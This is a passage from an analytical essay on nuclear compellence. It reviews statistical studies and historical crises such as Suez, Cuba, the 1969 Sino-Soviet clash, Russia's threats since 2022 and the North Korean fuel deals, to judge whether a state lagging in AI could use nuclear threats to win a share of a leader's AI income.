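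The same dataset can also record a victory for a state whose threat failed. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, so the United States and its allies drove it out. Many studies treat this as a success in a crisis, even though the threat failed to make Iraq withdraw without a war. A laggard that deterred the leader from bombing its missile bases might likewise win a crisis without receiving any AI income.

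Sechser notes that crisis data may also leave out compellent threats that worked at once, because a target that gives in immediately may never cause a crisis. Only about 27 percent of the crises in the International Crisis Behavior dataset from 1918 to 2001 overlap with a case on his list of compellent threats.

Kroenig's result may not be reliable even as a finding about crises. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed his data and found that the link between superiority and victory did not hold when they classified the cases and built the model in other reasonable ways. As their title suggests, they put more weight on whether a state's forces could survive an attack. Survivability would help the laggard only if its forces were more likely to survive than the leader's.

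In *The Disadvantage of Nuclear Superiority*, Fanlo and Sukin (2023) find that the state with more nuclear weapons tends to win a crisis when the two arsenals are similar in size, but that superiority brings no advantage when the gap is very large. They argue that a state with a tiny arsenal usually gives in before a crisis starts because it knows it could be annihilated. It holds out only if giving in would also threaten its existence, and then it will accept a great deal of risk. The superior state therefore faces such opponents in a crisis only when they are desperate.

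If that is right, a laggard with a small arsenal would be most formidable when it feared for its survival, and would probably drop its demand early if it could live comfortably without a tenth of the leader's AI gains.

Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, see the conflicting results as unsurprising because nuclear crises follow different logics, so the answer depends on which ones a researcher includes. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, go further and criticise the theory of nuclear superiority for treating unique events as interchangeable data points. They write that the outcome of at least one crisis depended on one person's decision about whether to use a nuclear weapon. Their criticism also applies to the skeptics' averages.

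### Counting only nuclear threats

A threat by a nuclear state may not involve nuclear weapons. Six of the forty-one failures in *Standoffs* are South African demands in the 1980s that neighbouring countries stop supporting African National Congress rebels. South Africa had not admitted to having nuclear weapons at the time. We can learn very little from its neighbours' refusal about how a government would respond to a threat against its cities.

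Downes and Glaser's main criticism of the debate is that few of the threats it studies were nuclear. Their January 2024 working paper counted nuclear compellent threats, including indirect ones such as putting nuclear bombers on alert. Only six of Sechser and Fuhrmann's fifty threats, or 12 percent, qualified. The proportion was 6 percent in Beardsley and Asal's data and 17 percent in Kroenig's. All three studies therefore mostly measure the effect of owning nuclear weapons, not of threatening to use them.

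Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that overt nuclear threats are rare. They included other cases because many of the scholars they disagree with believe that an arsenal influences every dispute its owner enters, even when nobody mentions it. Testing that belief requires looking at all of the owner's threats. In the discussion that Trager and colleagues published, Sechser and Fuhrmann called their evidence more than adequate for this test. Trager compared the situation to an officer directing traffic, whose gun probably has no effect on which way drivers turn.

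The broad comparison is thus good evidence that a laggard would gain little just by having missiles. There is much less evidence about what it would gain by openly threatening to use them. Downes and Glaser found only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, in nine cases, counting wartime threats, which Sechser leaves out.

Downes and Glaser judge that three of the ten threats worked: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat to the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. That is a success rate of 30 percent, but a single judgement can change it a lot. They say two of the ten threats were so vague or badly executed that they barely qualify, and excluding those would raise the rate to 38 percent. If all ten are counted but one of the three successes had some other cause, the rate would be 20 percent.

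Comparing the 30 percent with the 32 percent for non-nuclear states also doesn't show that nuclear threats are about as effective as ordinary ones. Downes and Glaser ask whether a nuclear threat contributed to the outcome, and they credit the United States with a success over Cuba even though the United States also made concessions. They are more interested in the conditions under which such threats succeed than in the rate.

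### Selection and surprise

Those conditions are hard to infer from past cases because the threats we observe are not a random sample of the threats states could have made. Downes and Glaser draw on Fearon's work to explain how these selection effects arise in a nuclear crisis.

Suppose the laggard demands a tenth of the leader's AI income and begins to interfere with the leader's shipping. A leader that cared little about the money would settle. If the leader refuses, a laggard that cared little would stop. Less determined governments drop out at each round, so the two that remain by the time anyone makes a nuclear threat are likely to be well matched, because each already knew about the other's missiles and continued anyway. Downes and Glaser call this the selection model. It implies that the outcome depends on what each government does during the crisis to show how much it cares, and that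 the size of the arsenals and the known stakes will not predict who gives way.

This could make nuclear threats look weaker than they are, because the laggard would be threatening only a leader that had already shown it was willing to resist. It could also make them look stronger. Downes and Glaser acknowledge that a state may not make a threat when it expects the target to refuse, in which case the threats we observe are the ones more likely to succeed.

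In their other model, surprise, the target did not expect a nuclear threat and so had no chance to avoid one. Japan in 1945, for example, did not know that the atomic bomb existed. In such cases a large nuclear advantage should help the challenger, since the target has not yet taken it into account. Downes and Glaser classify four of the ten threats as surprises, although the Cuban crisis has elements of both models. Two of those four succeeded, compared with one of the other six. The difference fits their theory, but one more success among the six would shrink it considerably.

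The leader has known about the laggard's missiles for decades, so a demand for a share would usually follow the selection model. The leader could still face a more limited surprise if it had never imagined that anyone would risk nuclear war over AI income. Downes and Glaser argue that an unexpected threat between states with comparable arsenals can only reveal that the challenger cares more than the target had thought, since it does not change what either can do to the other. A laggard would therefore gain from surprising the leader only if it cared that much or could make the leader think so.

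### Concessions without a threat

If governments give way to a nuclear state before it threatens them, those successes will be missing from any list of threats. Suppose, hypothetically, that a nuclear state has 100 disputes. In 40, the other side gives way before any threat is made because it fears the arsenal. In the other 60, the nuclear state makes a threat, which works 12 times. A state without nuclear weapons has 100 similar disputes, makes a threat in all of them and succeeds in 32. A researcher who saw only the threats would record a success rate of 20 percent for the nuclear state and 32 percent for the other, even though the nuclear state got its way in 52 disputes and the other state in only 32.

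Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for such hidden successes in several ways. They studied 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, whether or not anyone had made a threat. If fear of nuclear weapons led to quiet concessions, nuclear states should have obtained more of them than other states did. Perkovich reports that nuclear states won territorial concessions at a rate of 35 percent, against 36 percent for other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann also examined disputes in which one side acquired nuclear weapons partway through, since any later concession would be visible. Neither test can detect cases in which one side gave way before a dispute began.

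Downes and Glaser doubt that governments have often made concessions before a nuclear threat was issued. A government would not expect a nuclear threat over something minor, so any concession it made in advance would have to be large, and Downes and Glaser know of no examples. It would also have good reason to wait, because the threat might never come, and if it did, there would usually still be time to concede.

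Anderson, Debs and Monteiro argued the opposite in a 2019 article that Downes and Glaser discuss. They proposed that a state can win concessions simply by acquiring nuclear weapons, and they called this general nuclear compellence. When a state with weak conventional forces builds a nuclear arsenal, fighting it suddenly becomes much more dangerous. A stronger state may then accommodate it without any demand or threat.

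Downes and Glaser object that three of the four cases offered as evidence involve concessions from allies. The fourth is the American decision to recognise the People's Republic of China and downgrade relations with Taiwan, after China had become a nuclear power in the 1960s. The United States had other motives, including isolating the Soviet Union, and Downes and Glaser find no direct evidence that China's nuclear weapons influenced the decision. They compare the difficulty of proving such influence to that of proving that general deterrence stopped a war which might never have happened.

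Even if the theory is correct, a laggard in AI would gain less influence from its arsenal than a country that has just built its first bomb. The laggard's arsenal is old, so other governments' policies already reflect whatever quiet influence it brings. AI would make the leader richer without changing the laggard's weapons. A nervous leader might still relax its controls on chip exports to keep the laggard calm, but it could also have commercial reasons for doing so, and outsiders could not tell how much the missiles had contributed.

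### Demands for money or a vote

Sechser and Fuhrmann list no demand by a nuclear state for a payment, a share of technology or a vote in an international body. Most of the demands they list were for the target to withdraw troops, stop supporting rebels, hand over people or release hostages. Sechser's full list of 210 threats includes 15 demands for reparations, meaning money or other concessions to make up for a perceived injustice. Among these are French and British demands on Germany after the First World War, when nobody had nuclear weapons and Germany had just been defeated.

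Nuclear states may have avoided demanding money because they expected to fail, or because they wanted other things more. The data are not enough to show which explanation is right, and if the first is, a laggard's chance of success would be lower than the average. So there is no good reason to give a demand for a tenth of the leader's AI income a 20 or 30 percent chance of success.

The target would also be unusual. Only seven of the listed demands went to a state with its own nuclear weapons. Three of the seven succeeded, over Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962 and 1970, and all three were demands to remove military forces or stop building a base.

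A few of the demands in *Standoffs* resemble things a laggard might ask for besides money. The United States made Iraq readmit weapons inspectors in 1997 but failed to do so a year later, when Britain joined the threat. A laggard might similarly demand inspectors in the leader's AI laboratories, although the leader, unlike Iraq, could respond with nuclear weapons. In 1969 the Soviet Union demanded that China take part in talks about their border, which is about as close as any of these cases comes to a demand for a voice in decisions. Sechser and Fuhrmann's main analysis counts that threat as a failure because China complied only after some fighting, while Downes and Glaser count it as a success. China came to the talks but refused to make any concessions.

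## Cases in which a nuclear state made demands under threat

Ten nuclear compellent threats are too few for statistical analysis, but historians can examine each one. For each case, they need to establish what the threatening state demanded, how it made the threat, what each side had at stake, what happened, and whether the threat caused the outcome. Causation is the hardest to establish because a government that gives way under threat usually has other reasons to do so.

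### Suez: the rockets and the pound

In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Israel invaded Egypt's Sinai peninsula on 29 October, and Britain and France, which had secretly planned the operation with Israel, began bombing Egypt two days later. On 5 November, as British and French troops landed, the Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin demanded that the two countries stop, in letters that appear in Keesing's Record of World Events' *Marshal Bulganin's Messages to President Eisenhower, Sir Anthony Eden, M. Mollet* (1956). In his letter to the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, he asked what position Britain would have been in if more powerful states had attacked it, perhaps with "rocket weapons", and later declared that Moscow would crush the aggressors by force. Downes and Glaser count his hypothetical question among the most explicit nuclear threats on record,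 since governments rarely make such threats directly.

Britain accepted a ceasefire the day after the threat, which suggests the threat worked, but Britain was also running short of dollars. In *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, Boughton (2001) describes how speculators bet against the pound while the Bank of England spent its reserves to hold the exchange rate at $2.80. The Bank believed that if its reserves fell below $2 billion, markets would expect a devaluation. The United States opposed the invasion and would not help until Britain obeyed a United Nations resolution calling for a ceasefire and withdrawal.

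The date of the withdrawal helps show whether Soviet threats or American economic pressure caused it. British troops stayed in Egypt for four weeks after Bulganin's letter, even though Moscow threatened on 10 November to send "volunteers" to the region. Harold Macmillan, the finance minister, was due to reveal on 4 December that reserves had fallen below the floor. On 3 December the government announced that the troops would leave, and the US Treasury secretary then backed a $1.3 billion package from the International Monetary Fund. The ceasefire is harder to explain because both pressures were present on 6 November. Still, Downes and Glaser report that Eden and his colleagues did not seem very worried by the Soviet threat, and that scholars almost unanimously credit American economic pressure.

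Moscow had much less at stake in Egypt than Britain and France did, and according to Downes and Glaser it also could not hit either country with nuclear weapons. Maloney (2026), in *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back*, disputes the second point. The new Soviet missile could have reached Britain and France only from bases in Eastern Europe, but the Soviet Union also had hundreds of suitable bombers, and three regiments in Ukraine stood ready with nuclear weapons. But Maloney agrees that Britain and France left because of the United States. If he is right about the bombers, the threat failed because of doubts about Moscow's will. A laggard with excellent missiles would face the same doubts if it demanded a tenth of another country's AI income.

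Maloney also finds that the superpowers kept signalling to each other until December. On 19 and 20 November more than twenty Soviet bombers flew from Moscow towards the North Pole. From 29 November the United States sent 72 bombers towards the Arctic, some carrying nuclear bombs without their cores. Soviet activity then died down, and Maloney infers that Khrushchev had understood the message, although Khrushchev's memoirs do not mention it. Maloney finds no adequate explanation for the Soviet flight but suspects it was meant to test how far President Eisenhower would go. Moscow attached no clear demand to the flight, so Eisenhower could hardly have complied even if the bombers had frightened him.

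The United States got its way at Suez by withholding money that Britain needed. In a dispute over AI gains, the country leading in AI would probably be the one able to do this.

### Berlin and Cuba

Khrushchev tried a more sustained campaign to get American, British and French troops out of West Berlin, which was surrounded by East Germany. He backed his demands with more than twenty nuclear tests in the autumn of 1958 and about fifty in the autumn of 1961. Both sides had a lot at stake, because East Germany was losing citizens through the city and the Western powers feared that their allies would stop trusting them if they abandoned it.

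Khrushchev then weakened his own threat by extending his deadlines and eventually cancelling them, as Downes and Glaser recount. He never signed the treaty with East Germany that would have forced the Western powers to test whether they could still reach West Berlin. American officials concluded that he would not act, and the troops stayed. Some scholars count the crises as a Soviet success because West Germany went without nuclear weapons, but Downes and Glaser find little support for this. East Germany stopped the loss of its citizens in August 1961 by building a wall, a fait accompli that did not require the West to hand over anything.

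A year later Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy demanded that Khrushchev dismantle and withdraw them under UN supervision. Kennedy blockaded the island, prepared an invasion and raised the alert level of American nuclear forces twice, the second time to one step below the maximum. The United States had far stronger nuclear and conventional forces. But Kennedy believed that attacking Cuba would lead to a nuclear war, in which the damage to the United States would far exceed anything at stake on the island.

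Khrushchev removed the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Downes and Glaser count this as a success for both leaders, each of whom made concessions because he expected a conventional war to turn nuclear.

The nuclear alert seems to have mattered less than the invasion force. By 25 October Khrushchev had decided that he could not keep the missiles in Cuba without a war, and news of the higher alert reached Moscow too late to affect that decision. The alert may have affected what he demanded in return. After hearing of it, he asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba. When the Americans still did not attack, he decided that an invasion was less imminent and that he could ask for more, so he also demanded the removal of the American missiles in Turkey.

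The Cuban missile crisis is a poor model for a state that lags in AI and wants a share of the income from it. Kennedy could threaten to invade Cuba and destroy the missiles, and nuclear weapons made that conventional threat more frightening, but the lagging state cannot seize the income it wants.

In the discussion that Trager and colleagues published, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley suggests judging the crisis from the situation before Soviet missiles arrived in Cuba. On that view, the Soviet Union coerced the United States into removing its missiles from Turkey and giving assurances to Fidel Castro's government. The weaker nuclear power created a new danger and won concessions for ending it. A laggard might do the same by starting an alarming military programme and offering to stop in return for chips. But Khrushchev obtained only two one-time concessions, a promise and the removal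 of some missiles, and he came close to nuclear war to get them.

### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a tiny uninhabited island in the river between the two countries, and killed about thirty soldiers. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) argues that Mao Zedong meant to deter the Soviet Union from bullying China, whereas Soviet leaders saw the ambush as plain aggression. Two weeks later they retaliated with tanks and about 10,000 artillery rounds, and then asked China to resume border talks, last held in 1964.

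The demand was modest because the Soviet Union was not asking China to give up any land before the talks. But China first wanted Moscow to admit that the nineteenth-century treaties defining the border were "unequal", and Moscow refused. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, telephoned Mao in March, the Chinese operator would not connect him. China replied to a formal proposal in April with "please calm down a little and do not get excited".

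At first, Soviet nuclear threats had no more effect than the telephone call. In March, Soviet radio stations broadcast warnings in Mandarin about the power of Soviet missiles, mainly to deter further attacks, while officials in Moscow denied making any threat. In June, Soviet bombers moved east and practised attacking mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites. Downes and Glaser treat these exercises as the first compellent threat of the crisis. Mao still rejected a Soviet proposal for high-level meetings in July. Downes and Glaser think he did not believe that Soviet leaders cared enough about the border to fight a nuclear war over it, and that the Soviet denials may have made the threat less credible.

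The second threat was less direct. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Soviet representatives asked similar questions of communist parties in Australia, Finland and Italy. On 27 August CIA director Richard Helms told reporters about these enquiries. The Chinese leadership began organising the evacuation of large cities that day, and the next day it ordered a general mobilisation in the border provinces.

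According to Gerson, Beijing probably reasoned that Washington would not have made the enquiries public unless it took the danger seriously. He adds that a state is unlikely to raise such a question with other governments unless it intends to act. A border clash on 13 August had also frightened Beijing. Soviet troops had killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, where China felt particularly exposed, and Chinese leaders could no longer explain such attacks as revenge for Zhenbao.

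American officials were less sure that the threat was real. According to declassified records introduced in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001), the State Department told President Nixon that Davydov had probably asked out of curiosity, and that the chance of a Soviet attack was less than even. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed, writing that the Soviets would not ask such questions lightly. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was helping to intimidate China, testing American reactions to a real plan, or both. The most effective nuclear threat of the crisis may therefore have worked partly by luck.

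China gave way in stages. Premier Zhou Enlai met Kosygin at Beijing airport on 11 September, but China dropped its condition about the treaties only on 7 October, and talks opened on 20 October. A rival explanation is that China agreed to talks to bring Washington closer, because Romanian diplomats had told Beijing that Nixon wanted better relations and Chinese advisers thought border talks with Moscow would help. Downes and Glaser reply that no direct evidence connects the Romanian message to Mao's decision, while the evidence that Chinese leaders feared a nuclear attack is overwhelming. The evidence that a nuclear threat changed what the target did is stronger in this case than in any other post-war case.

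The Soviet Union gained little from threatening China, since Moscow made most of the concessions in the talks. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore call the threat a feeble success, while Downes and Glaser answer that Moscow had made it only to get China to negotiate. The two countries reached no conclusive settlement for more than a decade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). A state behind in AI that used nuclear threats to obtain talks with the leading state could likewise get the talks but no agreement.

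The threat also did lasting damage to the assurance that China would be safe if it complied. Chinese leaders came to suspect that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, and Mao and others left Beijing in mid-October. On 18 October, two days before the talks opened, China put its small nuclear force on full alert for the only time in its history. Gerson thinks this reaction went far beyond what Moscow had intended. China had had nuclear weapons for only five years, so Soviet leaders believed they could destroy its arsenal in a first strike. If a state that was behind in AI frightened a leading state with a large arsenal, the leading state's alert would be much more dangerous than China's was.

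### An alert without an explanation

While China prepared for a Soviet attack, Nixon was trying to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to settle. He had privately warned the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, of "measures of great consequence and force" unless peace talks made a breakthrough by 1 November 1969, and Ho had rebuffed him. Nixon then put American nuclear forces on alert from 13 to 30 October, and bombers armed with nuclear weapons flew in circles over the polar ice.

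Nixon wanted Soviet intelligence, but not American voters, to notice the alert. Downes and Glaser write that he kept it so limited that it looked like a bluff, and that nobody clearly linked it to Vietnam. Soviet leaders had to guess what he wanted. They could even have taken the alert as a threat to intervene in their dispute with China, a possibility that Nixon and Kissinger apparently had not considered. The war continued. The episode is weak evidence about whether a well-explained threat would have worked, but it is an extreme example of the missing connection between threat and demand that Schelling warned about.

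A laggard could easily repeat this mistake. If it put its submarines on alert because the leader had slowed its access to AI models, the leader might think the alert was about Taiwan or the Baltic. Stating the reason publicly would prevent this confusion but make it more humiliating for the leader to give way.

### Russia's threats since 2022

Russia's nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine have been mainly deterrent. On 24 February 2022, as the invasion began, President Vladimir Putin warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences they had never experienced. Three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. NATO countries neither sent troops to fight nor tried to close Ukraine's skies to Russian aircraft. Putin's threats don't fully explain this restraint, because President Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to fight in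 Ukraine before the invasion began.

The threats did less to stop the supply of weapons. Western governments sent longer-range rockets, then tanks, then fighter aircraft, each a fairly small step beyond the last. In November 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles deep into Russia. Russia responded by widening the circumstances in which its doctrine allows nuclear use, and by firing a new type of missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro. Fear of escalation probably delayed some of the deliveries, since American officials openly gave it as a reason for caution. The delay helped Russia without requiring Western governments to give up anything they already had.

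Putin came closest to nuclear compellence in September 2022, when Ukraine was retaking territory. He said that Russia would use all available means to defend its land and that he was not bluffing. Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian provinces part of Russia. The declaration nominally changed the status quo, so a threat to make Ukraine halt its offensive could be presented as a threat to protect Russian territory. By Sechser's material test, the threat was at least partly compellent, because Ukraine would have had to stop something it was already doing.

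Biden warned in October that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis. Ukraine kept advancing, and in November Russian troops abandoned the city of Kherson, about six weeks after Putin had declared it Russian. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. The threat failed even though Putin had worded his demand as the defence of Russia's own territory and had a far greater personal stake in the war than any government would have in a tenth of another country's AI income.

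In January 2024, Downes and Glaser included none of these threats in their list of ten. They thought Putin might still make a nuclear compellent threat if Russia's position worsened, and that the threat could win at least limited concessions. Much would depend on whether Russia visibly prepared to launch a weapon. Ukraine had already shown great resolve by resisting a nuclear power, and Russia would have to consider how NATO might respond.

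Later assessments suggest that the threats have lost their effect but that the danger of nuclear use remains. In March 2025 the American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment still listed possible nuclear use among the risks of a continuing war. Kritik Bakış's 2026 essay, by contrast, stressed Russia's restraint after the drone attacks on its air bases. Both can be right, because a state whose routine threats rarely work may still be dangerous if it faces a severe defeat.

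In 2025, after President Trump set Russia a deadline for a ceasefire in Ukraine, the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Russia's automated nuclear retaliation system. Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia, and in October his government imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies. Medvedev did not speak for Putin and made no precise demand, so this is weak evidence about whether nuclear threats can prevent economic pressure. But it fits the earlier pattern, in which Russia's threats did more to keep Western soldiers out of the war than to limit other kinds of pressure.

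### The ultimatum that was never sent

None of these governments demanded a lasting say in how another country used a new technology. Some people wanted the United States to make such a demand between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. The best known was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later became a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament.

The United States had made the demand peacefully. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium mines and nuclear plants. The authority would inspect every country, and no government could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and objected to losing its veto. It had reason to be suspicious, since the plan would have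 opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs.

Russell argued that countries that favoured international control should form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined and accepted inspection. He thought at first that Moscow would probably give way. When the BBC asked him in 1959 what would have happened if Moscow had refused, he replied that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Winston Churchill made a similar argument in October 1948, when he was leader of the opposition in Britain. He said the West should present its demands before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

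The United States was not well prepared for a war with the Soviet Union. It had nine bombs in the middle of 1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in the middle of 1948, none of them assembled. Only around thirty of its aircraft could carry them. It had also sent most of its wartime army home, while large Soviet forces remained in central Europe. Russell wrote in May 1948 that the Soviet army might overrun Western Europe in such a war, and that no later reconquest could undo the destruction. He still thought the war would be worth fighting, but he no longer expected Moscow to yield without one.

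The demand was also unusually hard to enforce. The Soviet government would have had to admit foreign inspectors to its mines and factories for decades. If it had agreed and then obstructed the inspectors five years later, the United States would have had to threaten war again, by then perhaps against a country with its own bombs. The Americans might have had to occupy the Soviet Union to be sure of compliance, and fifty bombs would not have made that possible.

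American officials did not feel much urgency either. In July 1949 American intelligence estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Many Americans also thought it wrong to start a war to prevent a later one. When Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews suggested in August 1950 that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", the Truman administration disowned the speech. It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most, because President Truman never came close to sending an ultimatum.

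The roles in this case were the reverse of those in a dispute over AI. The country ahead in the new technology would have threatened a country that was behind and could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A laggard demanding a vote on the leader's AI systems would be threatening a richer country that probably had a large arsenal. It would need the same kind of lasting access that the Baruch plan required, and it would be asking from a much weaker position. But it might have much more to fear. Americans in 1946 could live with a Soviet refusal, while a laggard that expected to lose its deterrent might feel unable to live with a refusal from the leader.

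### What a yearly payment would add

Most of these demands called for a single act that the threatening government could see for itself. One exception was India's demand in the 2001–2002 crisis that Pakistan stop supporting terrorist groups. India moved 800,000 troops to the border, repositioned nuclear-capable missiles and threatened nuclear retaliation if Pakistan used nuclear weapons first. Downes and Glaser write that Pakistan's president made superficial concessions and soon reversed them.

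| Demand | What would satisfy it | How the threatener could check |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Egypt, 1956 | One withdrawal | Reports of troops boarding ships |
| Leave West Berlin, 1958 and 1961 | One withdrawal | Soviet forces around the city would see it |
| Remove the missiles from Cuba, 1962 | One withdrawal | Aerial photographs |
| Return to border talks, 1969 | Delegates arriving at a meeting | The other delegation would be in the room |
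| Press North Vietnam to settle, 1969 | Soviet pressure until it worked | Hardly at all, since it would be private |
| Stop supporting terrorist groups, 2001–02 | Restraint for as long as India cared | Intelligence, which Pakistan could dispute |
| Accept control of atomic energy, proposed 1945–49 | Inspection without an end date | The inspectors themselves |
| A tenth of AI income | A payment every year | Company accounts, after an argument over definitions |

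The demands over Cuba and the border talks succeeded, and each required a single visible act. The demands over Berlin also required a single visible act, but they failed. Nixon's demand and India's both required continued cooperation, and neither achieved it. Two cases, one of them badly bungled, can't establish a rule, but they don't suggest that a state lagging in AI could secure continued cooperation through nuclear threats. Japan did obey for years after it surrendered in 1945, but American troops occupied the country to ensure this, and Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

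Among these crises, the closest thing to a demand for money came during Suez. On 15 November 1956, Bulganin wrote to Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, demanding that Israel leave Egypt, return Egyptian property and pay compensation for war damage, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Second Exchange with Soviet Premier Bulganin Regarding Threat Situation in Sinai*. Ben-Gurion replied with a detailed account of why Israel had gone to war. The compensation was for past damage, not a share of Israel's future income. Downes and Glaser also read Bulganin's first letter to Israel as containing no nuclear threat, unlike his letters to Britain and France.

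To collect a tenth of the leader's AI income by threat, a laggard would have to frighten the leader as badly as Moscow frightened Beijing in August 1969, and keep it frightened. Moscow stopped making nuclear threats once the talks began, and China conceded nothing further. If the laggard renewed its threat each year and never carried it out, the leader might come to discount it, as Western governments discounted Khrushchev's deadlines over Berlin. If the laggard made each threat more alarming than the last, the leader could come to expect an attack whether or not it paid.

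## Cases of payment for nuclear restraint, and of peaceful defeat

Several governments have obtained fuel, money or technology by agreeing to forgo nuclear weapons. These bargains are the best evidence that a weak state can profit from nuclear capability. But those governments gave up weapons or the means of making them, whereas a laggard that makes a nuclear compellent threat offers only not to fire. The Soviet collapse is evidence against weak states profiting from nuclear capability. The Soviet Union had more nuclear weapons than any other country when it lost its allies and then broke up, but it never threatened to use them to prevent this.

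### Reactors and oil for North Korea

In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members, apart from five recognised nuclear powers, promise not to build nuclear weapons. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that could produce plutonium, a partly built plant for extracting it, and two larger reactors under construction. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon in June 1994, but that October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. The agreement ended an 18-month crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

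North Korea agreed to freeze these facilities and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States promised two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. It founded a consortium with Japan and South Korea, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to deliver the reactors and oil. Nuclear Engineering International reported a budget of $4.6 billion for the reactors, with South Korea paying 70 percent and Japan $1 billion. The United States paid for oil. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2011) puts the American contribution through KEDO at about $404 million, or roughly $45 million a year from 1995 to 2003.

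North Korea received oil until late 2002 but never got a reactor. KEDO was supposed to finish two reactors by 2003 but poured the first concrete only in August 2002. That October, American officials reported that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which is another route to a bomb. KEDO stopped supplying oil from December. North Korea then expelled the international inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT and restarted Yongbyon. KEDO abandoned the reactors in May 2006, and South Korea and Japan wrote off their losses, according to Fox News' *U.S., Japan Formally Kill Off North Korea Nuke Deal*. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon five months later.

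Both sides benefited from the deal while it lasted. North Korea received oil, and it made no new plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. But from 1998 Congress released the money only if the president certified progress in nuclear and missile talks, so the oil depended each year on politicians who disliked paying for it. A yearly share of AI income would have the same weakness.

A smaller deal in 2007 is closer to the laggard's position, because North Korea had already tested a bomb. Five countries promised it a million tonnes of fuel oil, or equipment of equal value, for disabling its plutonium facilities in stages. Manyin and Nikitin count about 745,000 tonnes delivered by March 2009. The American fifth cost $146 million, which implies the whole package was worth about $730 million. Japan delivered nothing because of a separate dispute over North Korea's abduction of Japanese citizens. North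 Korea quit the talks after the United Nations condemned its rocket launch in April 2009, and it tested another bomb in May. It had thus been paid to limit its plutonium production while keeping its weapons.

### Threatening to build

Volpe's *Atomic Leverage* (2017) explains how a country can bargain with nuclear latency by threatening to build nuclear weapons rather than to use them. If the target refuses, the country can carry out the threat without destroying itself, and may be glad to have the weapons. A threat to build therefore comes much closer than a threat to use to meeting Sechser and Fuhrmann's condition that the challenger can punish the target without losing much itself.

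The target has reasons to make concessions even if it expects no attack. An adversary loses military advantage when a weak rival gets the bomb. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) points out that a protector worries that a newly armed ally will drag it into a local war. Many of the countries that sought concessions this way were American allies. Italy wanted military help, Japan wanted the United States to return Okinawa, and South Korea tried to acquire the means to make plutonium so that American troops would stay.

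Too little nuclear capability weakens a country's threat to build a bomb, while too much weakens its assurance that it will stop if paid. Nobody pays a country with one small research reactor to stop, because it is far from having a bomb. A country with tonnes of weapons material and half-assembled warheads is frightening, but the target will doubt that it would stop. Each step towards the bomb also makes the programme harder to reverse. Volpe finds that countries are usually in the best position to bargain when they first become able to produce plutonium or enriched uranium.

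*Leveraging Latency* (Volpe, 2023) reports that some states used this tactic to win concessions from superpowers, but many others tried it and failed. A visible programme can also invite an attack, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. Libya traded away its centrifuges in 2003 for relief from sanctions, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government.

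These cases don't refute the skeptics directly, because Sechser and Fuhrmann studied threats by states that already had nuclear weapons. They may even suggest that a country has more to bargain with just before it gets the bomb than afterwards.

### What Ukraine was paid

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left Ukraine with about 1,900 strategic warheads, missiles and bombers designed to strike the United States, and about 2,500 shorter-range warheads. Russia removed the shorter-range warheads by May 1992, and Ukrainian troops guarded the strategic ones. But as Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Disintegration of the USSR*, only the Russian president had the equipment and codes to launch the missiles. Ukraine's president could only refuse consent to a launch and rely on a general to respect his refusal. Ukraine also had no plants for enriching uranium or extracting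 plutonium, so it could not have replaced the warheads as they aged.

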